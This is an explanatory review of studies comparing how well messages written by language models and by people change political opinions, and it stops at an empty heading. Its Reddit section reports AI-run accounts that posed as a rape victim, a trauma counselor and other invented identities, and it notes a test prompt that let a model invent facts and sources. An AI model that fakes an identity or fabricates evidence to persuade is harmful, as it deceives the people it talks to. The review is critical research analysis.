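# How GPT-3-written policy messages compare with human-written ones in changing opinions

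## What the Stanford experiments tested and found

In late 2022, researchers at Stanford University tested whether GPT-3 could write political messages that change people's opinions. GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to an instruction. The messages had a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read one ended up about 2 to 4 points more supportive of the policy it argued for than people who read an unrelated text. Messages written by ordinary people had about the same effect. The research first appeared as a preprint, *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2023). The final version, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), was published in Nature Communications in July 2025 and reports three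 experiments with 4,829 American participants.

### GPT-3 and the survey experiment

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a network with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples to do a new task well. GPT-3 could attempt a task from a plain instruction or a few examples, and it could produce news articles that human judges had difficulty telling from human-written ones. By the end of 2022, OpenAI was selling access to improved versions that followed instructions more reliably, so anyone could get a persuasive message with a one-sentence request.

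In a survey experiment, researchers measure a message's effect by asking people for their opinion, assigning them at random to read different texts, and asking again. Answers can shift for reasons unrelated to the text, for instance because people think about the question longer the second time. Researchers measure that shift with a control group, whose members get no persuasive message on the issue. If support rises by 4 points among readers of a persuasive message and by 1 point in the control group, the persuasive effect is 3 points.

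A different sample of participants would have given a slightly different estimate, so researchers report each effect with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. They call an effect statistically significant when that interval excludes zero.

### How the experiments worked

Participants read a short explanation of a policy and rated their support for it on five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score. Participants then read a randomly assigned text and answered the same questions again. Each text was a static message, a fixed text that a person reads once without any exchange with its author.

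Studies 1 and 2 each had four groups, one of which read a message written by GPT-3. In Study 1, the researchers asked GPT-3 for a message that could persuade a reader to agree with a total smoking ban in public places, using a prompt that began "Please try your best to write a message of about 200 words". They generated 50 messages this way and showed each reader in this group one at random.

Another group read one of 50 messages by lay writers, people recruited online who had no professional experience of persuasion. The writers got the same instruction as the model, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. Only people who rated their support for the policy at 60 or higher could write, so nobody had to argue for a policy they opposed.

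The "Human-in-the-Loop" group read AI messages chosen by 300 other people, who each looked at five and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. The control group read a human-written text about residential mobility, the history of skiing or event licensing in a midsize town.

Bai and colleagues then estimated the effects with a regression, which for Studies 1 and 2 has this form:

support after = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × human + b₃ × selected AI + c × support before + error

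Each of the three group terms is 1 for people in that group and 0 for everyone else, so the control group is 0 on all three. b₁ is therefore the persuasive effect of the AI messages, in points, comparing people who started from the same level of support. Averaging over 50 texts of each kind prevents a single unusually good or bad message from deciding the result. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, publicly fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data. They did not predict whether the model or the lay writers would do better.

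Study 1 used a convenience sample from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, that included 551 Democrats and 219 Republicans. The researchers recruited a politically balanced sample for Study 2, with 780 Democrats and 760 Republicans. Study 3's sample matched the US population on gender, race and age. This study had only an AI group and a control group. Each participant saw one of four policies, and there were 15 AI messages for each policy.

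| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration |
| Model | GPT-3 (Text-Davinci-002) | GPT-3.5 (Text-Davinci-003) | GPT-3.5 (Text-Davinci-003) |
| Participants | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Effect of AI messages | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
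| Effect of human messages | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | Not tested |
| Effect of AI messages that people selected | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | Not tested |

*Persuasive effects in points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals, from Bai and colleagues.*

This report uses the article's names for the models. OpenAI places Text-Davinci-002 in the GPT-3.5 series, so the models in the three studies were more closely related than those names suggest.

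### What the numbers support

There is good evidence that the AI messages moved opinion, since every interval in the table lies above zero. This evidence covers gun control, which deeply divides Americans, as well as the less partisan smoking ban. In Studies 1 and 2, readers of AI messages also rated the policies as smarter, more compassionate and more ethical than the control group did, by 3 to 5 points, and the human messages had almost identical effects.

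Human selection may have made the AI messages slightly more persuasive. Pooled over the two studies, the selected messages changed opinions by 0.94 points more than the unselected ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so the benefit could be anywhere from zero to nearly 2 points.

The experiments compared AI messages with those of lay writers on only two policies, the smoking ban and the assault weapons ban. Study 3, which covered the carbon tax, the child tax credit and parental leave, had no human-written messages. Early accounts implied a broader comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, reported that AI messages were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics" and listed those three policies among those where AI messages raised support.

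The AI messages changed opinions by 0.26 points more than the human messages in Study 1 (interval −1.60 to 2.12) and by 0.52 points less in Study 2 (interval −1.74 to 0.70). Neither difference is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two kinds of message are equally persuasive. Bai and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the AI messages were "as persuasive as" those of lay humans, and used the milder "similarly effective" in the abstract of the 2025 article.

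The milder wording is better. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant difference can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, around half of research papers contain the mistake of treating such a result as proof of no effect.

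In Study 2, the human messages had an effect of 2.35 points. The data are compatible with AI messages doing anywhere from 1.74 points worse, about three-quarters of the human effect, to 0.70 points better. The study was also not designed to detect moderate differences. Its sample gave it a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 1.87 points, which is most of the human effect.

Researchers use an equivalence test to show that two things are practically equal. They choose in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible. In the usual version, as Tomek and colleagues describe it, the whole 90% confidence interval must fall within that margin. The article reports no such test, but its published intervals imply 90% intervals of roughly −1.3 to 1.8 points for Study 1 and −1.5 to 0.5 for Study 2. Both studies would pass with a margin of 2 points in either direction, but not with a margin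 of 1. A 2-point margin is generous, given that the effect of the human-written messages in Study 2 was only 2.35 points.

A standard weighted average of the differences in the two studies is about −0.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.3 to 0.7. Combining the studies reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but AI messages could still be about half as effective as human ones, or somewhat more effective.

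Bai and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for equality, the Bayes factor. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, define it as a ratio:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no difference ÷ probability of the data if there is some difference

Unlike a non-significant result, a Bayes factor can count as evidence that GPT-3-written and human-written messages were equally persuasive. A value near 1 means the data favor neither equality nor a difference, and by convention a value above 10 is strong evidence for no difference. The article reports 24.57 for Study 1 and 22.74 for Study 2.

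But the size of the factor depends on what "some difference" means. The researcher has to say in advance which differences are plausible, and the calculation averages how probable the data are under each of them. Including large differences, which these data clearly contradict, lowers that average and makes the hypothesis of no difference look stronger by comparison. A small difference can still fit the data about as well as no difference. Suppose that human messages were better by exactly 1 point in Study 2, which would be over 40% of their effect. The observed gap of 0.52 points is almost halfway between 0 and 1, so the data are about as probable under that hypothesis as under no difference. Halsey calls this kind of comparison between two exact values a likelihood ratio, and here it is close to 1.

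Two of the article's Bayes factors also look inconsistent. AI and human messages differed by 0.12 points in readers' ratings of how smart the policies were, with a Bayes factor of 48. They differed by 0.11 points in ratings of how compassionate the policies were, with a somewhat wider interval, yet the Bayes factor is far above 10,000. Both comparisons rest on practically the same readers, so sample size cannot explain the gap, and the calculations probably made different assumptions. The Bayes factors are a reason to doubt a large difference between AI and lay writers, but they do not narrow the intervals.

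### Who moved, and how readers saw the authors

The messages changed Democrats' opinions more than Republicans'. In the combined data from Studies 1 and 2, the estimated effect of an AI message was about 5 points larger for a strong Democrat than for a strong Republican (interval 2.16 to 8.16). For human messages, the gap was about 4 points. This analysis was exploratory. Every message argued for a policy, so the result may mean that Democrats are easier to persuade, or only that people move more readily toward positions their own side tends to hold.

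AI messages also worked better on people who already leaned toward the policy. Someone whose support started at 80 gained about 3 points more from an AI message than someone who started at 20, while the starting point made no measurable difference for human messages. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, describes this as AI nudging people deeper into their convictions.

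Readers did not know who had written their message, so the experiments compare the texts and do not measure the effect of telling readers that AI wrote a message. Few readers suspected a machine. In Study 2 the researchers asked who the author most likely was and offered choices such as an adult, an expert on the topic, an intelligent adolescent and an AI program. Among those who had read an AI message, 94.4% chose something other than the AI program, compared with 94.7% of those who had read a human message, so the two groups were about equally likely to suspect AI. The study took place in December 2022, when ChatGPT was only days or weeks old, and readers today might guess differently.

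On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI authors as better informed than the human authors (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5) and less angry (7.3). They rated the human authors 9.4 points higher on story-telling. Ratings of warmth, morality and creativity did not differ significantly. Word counts were consistent with these ratings. The AI messages used more long words and used "we" more often, but "I" made up only 0.01% of their words, against 0.66% for the lay writers.

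The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the persuasion ran through these impressions. For example, an AI message might make its author seem more logical, and that impression might then raise support for the policy. The estimated effects are small. They favor the AI messages by 0.38 points through logic, 0.40 through facts and evidence and 0.28 through lower anger, and the human messages by 0.60 points through seeming unique and 0.72 through seeming original.

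This is weak evidence about mechanism. The researchers randomly assigned which message each person read, but not how logical its author seemed to them. Being persuaded by a message may have led people to rate its author as more logical. Some other quality of the text could also have produced both the impression and the change of opinion. Bai and colleagues ask for caution here too. Walsh goes beyond the data when reporting that participants attributed the power of human appeals to narrative and personal experience. Participants only rated the authors, and the link between those ratings and persuasion comes from the statistical model.

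### Limits of the design

The human-written messages came from lay writers who had no training and no chance to test drafts on an audience, though a $100 prize for one writer in 50 gave them some incentive. The researchers accept this limitation and say that experts might still write more persuasive appeals than LLMs. They also acknowledge that better models have appeared since. In November 2023 they gave the Study 1 instruction to GPT-4, found its messages linguistically similar to GPT-3's, and concluded that the effects would likely persist. However, this comparison didn't measure how much the GPT-4 messages changed readers' opinions.

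The AI messages were also longer than the human ones, averaging 189 words against 158 in Study 1 and 285 against 242 in Study 2, close to a fifth more in both cases. If longer messages persuade better, length explains some of the model's parity with lay writers. Writing more could also be considered part of the model's performance, since the model and the lay writers had the same instruction. The article reports the lengths but doesn't discuss whether they affect the comparison.

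Studies 1 and 2 excluded people whose support was already above 95, because someone at 97 can rise by only 3 points. The exclusion came before random assignment, so it does not favor any group. However, the estimates describe people whose support had room to rise, and the average effect across the whole public would probably be smaller. Study 3 had no such rule and still found an effect of 3.15 points, so the exclusion cannot explain the basic result.

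The experiments measured only immediate effects. Participants gave their second answer right after reading, and there was no follow-up to test how long the changes lasted.

People who answer the same questions before and after reading an argument can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and some may change their answers to match, which psychologists call a demand effect. Bai and colleagues reply that earlier research seldom found such effects in online survey experiments, so demand alone is unlikely to explain the results, though they want further tests. A demand effect would not obviously favor the AI messages over the human ones, since readers thought people had written nearly all of them. But it would add the same few tenths of a point, or more, to the measured effect of both, making the ratio between them look closer to one than it is.

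## Other tests of AI-written against human-written text, and the effect of disclosure

In the Stanford experiments, GPT-3 matched lay writers who had no training in persuasion. Other researchers have compared language models with professional writers of persuasive text and with regular commenters on an online debating forum.

### Professional writers as the benchmark

*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared short messages from GPT-3 and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) urging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before the disease existed. Of the 92 messages it produced with three prompting methods, only 22 were accurate, relevant and recognizably persuasive without editing. The researchers picked ten acceptable messages to represent the model's best work and compared them with ten from the CDC.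 Each of the 852 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read one message with no author named.

The main outcome was perceived effectiveness, or how convincing readers found a message. Participants rated statements such as "This message made me stop and think" on a five-point scale. They also rated the strength of the argument and then gave their attitude toward vaccination on a nine-point scale. GPT-3's messages scored higher on all three measures, and again in a second sample. In the first sample, however, the gaps were small. The published group means differ by about 0.08 points in perceived effectiveness and 0.27 in attitude. Gaps of that size would not be significant in a simple comparison of two groups of about 400 people, so the reported significance probably depends on a model that takes vaccination status into account.

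Perceived effectiveness is weaker evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion. A reader can find a message well argued and still keep the same view, and people who already agree with a message tend to rate it highly. In this study, vaccinated readers rated the messages 0.8 to 1 point more effective than unvaccinated readers, roughly ten times the gap between the ratings of GPT-3 and CDC messages. The attitude question comes closer to measuring persuasion, because the two randomly assigned groups are comparable. But participants answered it only after reading, and there was no control group, so the study cannot show whether either kind of message changed anyone's attitude.

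For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns, probably run from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians. Each person answered for four topics without reading anything about them, as a control, and for two topics after reading an article on each.

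Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article, so the GPT-3 articles raised agreement by about five-sixths as much as the originals. These figures are shares of people who agreed, so they are not directly comparable with the point changes in the Stanford experiments.

A little human work made the GPT-3 articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%. When the researchers instead gave GPT-3 a clear statement of the claim and corrected the language of the example articles, agreement was 46.4%. Neither figure differs significantly from that for the original propaganda. When they used the edited prompts and kept only the best of the three articles on each topic,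 agreement was 52.7%, higher than for the original.

That last figure overstates how well GPT-3 did. The best article was the one that performed best in the same survey, so some of the winners were probably lucky, while the original propaganda had only one article per topic. The edited prompts also contained the claim that participants later judged. Goldstein and colleagues recognize that their procedure might favor GPT-3 in this way, so they also asked readers about credibility and writing style. GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists on both, though the standard was low, since only 38.7% of readers found the original articles trustworthy.

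*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against political consultants, a tougher benchmark. Eight people with experience in political messaging strategy wrote 18 messages arguing both sides of three divisive issues. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length, which removes one of the problems with the Stanford comparison. The 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, either read three messages or, as a control group, went straight to the questions. They rated their support for each position on a 0–100 scale.

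Averaged over the three issues, GPT-4's messages outperformed the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing for the stated position and by 2.35 points when arguing against it, but this advantage came almost entirely from one side of politics.

| Issue | Left-leaning message | Right-leaning message |
|---|---|---|
| Whether US elections are rigged | 0.86 (they are not) | 4.14 (they are) |
| Deportation of illegal immigrants | −0.07 (against) | 3.39 (for) |
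| Vaccine mandates | 1.49 (for) | 6.27 (against) |

*GPT-4's persuasive advantage over the consultants in points on the 0–100 scale, from Hackenburg and colleagues. Negative values favor the consultants.*

None of the differences for left-leaning messages is statistically significant. All three for right-leaning messages are, though the one on deportation is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is probably because all eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so there is no clear sign that they put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting only writers who supported the policy.

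The left-leaning messages therefore give the fairer comparison, and on those GPT-4 roughly matched the professionals. The professionals wrote only nine of these messages, so a few weak or strong ones could have shifted the result. Consultants also usually work in teams over weeks, and they write slogans or speeches more often than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

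### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Paid survey respondents know that they are taking part in research. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this by experimenting on users of r/changemyview without their knowledge. On this Reddit forum, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted replies without disclosing that AI had written them.

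The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by another model from the person's posting history. The third kind came from a model further trained on past comments that had earned deltas. In every case the software produced 16 candidate replies, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

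The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that 17% of the generic replies earned a delta (interval 12 to 23), compared with 18% of the personalized ones (13 to 25), 9% of those from the specially trained model (5 to 14), and 3% for human commenters. The researchers counted a delta for a human comment if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion that followed from it.

This apparently large advantage for AI rests on a weak comparison with human commenters. The study randomly assigned which kind of AI reply a post got, but not whether a person or an AI replied, so the human comments may differ in many other ways. People chose which posts to answer, and the 3% is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made. The AI accounts skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and each of their replies was the best of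 16 drafts.

The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic replies had a higher success rate than about 98% of those users, and than 96% of those with a long record of earning deltas. The researchers also found that faster replies didn't explain the result. These checks make it less likely that careless human commenters account for the whole gap, but the AI and human replies were still responding to different posts.

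The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only the 478 that were still online. This exclusion would have raised the AI success rate if people who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts. The researchers did not report applying the same exclusion to the human baseline. A delta is also a crude measure, because it records that a poster acknowledged some change of view but not how large the change was or whether it lasted.

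The AI accounts also lied about who they were. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of them and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum had found that most made no claim to authority of any kind.

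A language model did this coding, and the researchers checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. They did not compare the AI comments with human ones in the same discussions, or test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of AI-written arguments from the effect of false testimony. A human commenter who invented a relevant life story for every post might also have beaten the average.

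The deception was one of the main objections to the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators complained that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules prohibited AI-written comments. The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, replied that the forum depends on people trusting that they are not talking to bots.

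The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it declined to oppose publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the study was conducted (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The draft is therefore the only account of the results.

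### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

Readers usually can't tell AI-written messages from human ones, although they have become more suspicious. In the late 2023 experiment with political consultants, just over 22% of people who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, as did 25% of those who read the consultants' messages. In the Stanford study a year earlier, the figure was about 5% for both AI-written and human-written messages.

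Some lawmakers want AI-written content to carry a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether such a label changes how much a message persuades. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told each participant, at random, that an expert AI model had written the text, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. Participants rated their support for the policy before and after reading.

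The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The study had no control group, so this figure does not measure persuasion in the way the Stanford results do. The researchers also chose these policies because few people have firm views on them. Neither problem affects the comparison between labels.

People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (interval −2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is significant, even though 92% of people in the two labeled groups believed the label. The intervals rule out the AI label cancelling most of a message's effect, but it could still reduce the average shift by up to about 18% compared with no label and 30% compared with a human label.

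The one exception was older participants, among whom the AI label reduced the shift by 3.13 points compared with the human label (interval −5.80 to −0.46). The label's wording may matter too, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than the plain notice a law would probably require.

Karinshak and colleagues showed the same vaccine messages to 1,496 new participants, with a label naming the CDC, doctors or AI as the source, or with no label. GPT-3's messages scored 3.61 out of 5 for perceived effectiveness without a label and 3.28 with the AI label. The CDC's messages scored about the same with the AI label (3.45) as without a label (3.42). Participants also said they trusted AI less than doctors or the CDC.

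Readers may think worse of a text on learning that a machine wrote it, yet still accept the reasons it gives. Karinshak's data are consistent with this, because attitudes toward vaccination did not differ significantly between labels. People who saw the AI label were somewhat less favorable to vaccination than those who saw no label after reading GPT-3's messages, but more favorable after reading the CDC's. The study was too small to determine whether the label had a modest effect on attitudes.

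Most of the evidence that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive comes from readers' ratings of persuasiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which readers rated arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. In another experiment, disclosure made little difference to the ratings. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ratings of political messages do not reliably reflect how much the messages persuade, which is a good reason to give more weight to their own before-and-after measurements.

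Labels can change beliefs when the content itself serves as evidence. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. Every label they tested, including a plain "AI-generated" one, reduced belief in the posts' claims. Learning that AI made an image removes its apparent proof that something happened, but an argument for paying student-athletes gives the same reasons whoever wrote it.

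### The average across studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including those by Bai, Karinshak and Goldstein. A meta-analysis is a statistical average of results from separate studies. These studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit, Hedges' g:

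g = J × (average for LLM − average for humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary, and J corrects for small samples and is close to 1 in studies of this size. A positive g means the LLM was more persuasive.

The pooled difference was g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the LLM's advantage would be half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3. That interval is narrow by the usual standards of psychology, but it includes differences of 1 or 2 points, which would still matter next to effects as small as those in the Stanford experiments.

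The results also varied widely between studies. The researchers estimated that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is due to chance. The interval is for the average, so the difference in any particular setting could lie well outside it. Even with an average difference near zero, LLMs could do better than people in some settings and worse in others.

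The mix of studies makes this likely. The seven studies supplied 12 separate results, five from conversations in which the AI could respond to what people wrote. The human sources ranged from lay writers to the CDC and foreign propagandists. For Karinshak's study, the meta-analysis used perceived effectiveness, so the average combines changes in opinion with ratings of messages. The seven studies do not include the comparison with political consultants.

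An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and a broader range of AI communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that the meta-analysis found AI and humans had similar effects on attitudes and behavior, but AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. The finding on attitudes agrees with the newer result, which is reassuring, but it averages very different situations.

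Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the subject, and the use of a single message or a conversation explained the variation between studies. None had a significant effect on its own. When they combined all three in one statistical model, it accounted for 82% of the variation, and every factor appeared to matter.

This second result may come from overfitting, in which a statistical model is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. The combined model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn about this. It is also hard to separate the effect of the language model from the effect of the format, because all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results came from single messages and all the Claude results came from conversations.

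In the combined model, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appear more persuasive than GPT-4, relative to humans. But the dataset includes both generations only for single messages about health. The GPT-3 results there are ratings of ten hand-picked messages from Karinshak's study, while the GPT-4 results come from a study of stories written by ChatGPT. The older models' apparent advantage could easily come from how researchers selected the messages or measured persuasion.

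## Whether larger models or personal tailoring make a message more persuasive

Newer models have replaced GPT-3. If more capable models write more persuasive messages, the rough parity with lay writers in the Stanford experiments is out of date. A model might also outperform lay writers if it had information about each reader and used it to choose its arguments.

### Model size

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models on the same task in spring 2024. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable commercial models. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college,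 making 720 messages in total. Because models also differ in their post-training, the further training that shapes how they respond, the researchers trained all the open models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers.

The 25,982 American participants each read one AI message, one human-written message or nothing, then rated their support for the position on a 0–100 scale. A message from a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters) had a persuasive effect of 5.77 points (interval 4.07 to 7.48). This effect was larger than those in the Stanford experiments, but the researchers had picked issues on which people had changed their minds in an earlier study.

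Larger models were more persuasive. The effect rose by 1.26 points (interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, which gives a simple rule:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Under this formula, making a model ten times as large adds 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would add that much, and adding the same again would take 700 billion. Returns diminish as models grow, but the formula has no upper limit on the total gain.

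The case for a ceiling on persuasiveness rests on a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. It fit the data best of the several curves the researchers tried. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point from increasing model size from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, and only 1.25 points from increasing it to 30 trillion.

The curves fit the data similarly well. The researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others. The log-logistic curve missed by 1.40 points on average, the logarithmic one by 1.47 and a power law by 1.51. Yet the power law would allow future models to gain perhaps 5 points. The sizes of the two commercial models are also secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The log-logistic curve did better still when they assumed 1.7 trillion, as unconfirmed reports suggested. A leveling-off is therefore the best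 guess from these data, but it is an extrapolation from an analysis the researchers had not preregistered.

In direct comparisons, which don't depend on the choice of curve, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (GPT-3 has 25 times as many). No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. Researchers had written those ten messages for an earlier study and found them persuasive, so they were a higher standard than the messages lay people wrote for the Stanford experiments.

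Persuasiveness varied more between individual messages than between the models that wrote them. After accounting for model size and issue, the standard deviation was 3.42 points between messages and 0.98 points between models. A campaign might therefore gain more by generating and testing many messages than by switching to a larger model.

### Why larger models did better

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models are more persuasive because they complete the basic task more reliably. They gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no persuasive effect. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. When the researchers adjusted for this "task completion" score, the link between size and persuasion shrank toward zero and was no longer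 significant. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict persuasion.

If this explanation is right, small models persuade less because some of their messages are incoherent or off topic. Once a model reliably writes coherent text on the assigned topic, making it larger adds little persuasiveness.

The study can't prove this, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not randomly assign task completion, and models that stay on topic may also be better at something the researchers did not measure, such as choosing arguments. The score is also crude. Any competent message gets full marks, so the score can't be used to tell whether the best models write better arguments than merely competent ones.

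The researchers also did not train any model specifically to persuade, so the limit on persuasiveness could be higher for a model trained that way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in conversations, post-training can increase a model's persuasiveness more than greater size does.

### Newer generations of models

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compared its own models in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). It tested five models from three generations on 28 less polarized topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument of about 250 words and rated their support again. Lay writers competing for a bonus wrote the human arguments.

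Each generation was more persuasive than the last among both the small, fast models and the large ones. The human arguments were still the most persuasive on average, though not significantly more so than Claude 3 Opus's.

This trend doesn't show that size makes models more persuasive, because successive generations also differ in their training data and post-training. The comparison with people is also flawed, because Anthropic averaged the results of four prompts, one of which allowed the model to invent facts and sources. That prompt was the most persuasive overall, so invented evidence may account for part of the models' score. As a control, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. This result is weak evidence of how much people's answers drift when researchers ask them twice about an unfamiliar policy.

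Still, in both studies, better models approached the persuasiveness of the human-written messages, and none clearly exceeded it. But the most capable models in both date from early 2024.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, conclude that recent gains in general capability have made LLMs substantially more persuasive. But they tested conversations, not single messages. In August 2025, participants chatted with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, typically for seven turns in which the chatbot wrote about 600 words. The chats raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A second experiment in November, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did not compare the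 chatbots with human persuasion. The Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was the least.

These results are consistent with a limit on how persuasive a single message can be. A chatbot can answer objections and has room for three times as many words, and the experiments had no group that read a static message. They also measured the share of people who agreed with a policy rather than the average change on a 0–100 scale.

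The link between general capability and persuasiveness is uncertain. Chen and colleagues infer it from an earlier experiment in a similar setting, in which Claude 3.5 did no better than campaign advertisements. They did not test an older model alongside the new ones. Grok 4's last place also fits poorly with their conclusion, because they cite its score on a difficult expert-level exam, about double that of an OpenAI model released three months earlier, as a sign of the leap in capability.

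The closest evidence on single messages from a newer model comes from charity appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), GPT-4.5 wrote tweet-length donation appeals. Participants saw six appeals for different cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, an AI appeal received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and one by a student or graduate in the behavioral sciences received 12.7%. In the second, an AI appeal received 13.3%, and one by a lay writer competing for a prize received 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but each amounts to a fraction of a cent. The bonus was also fixed, so giving more to one charity left less for the others or for the participant.

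### Tailoring the message to the reader

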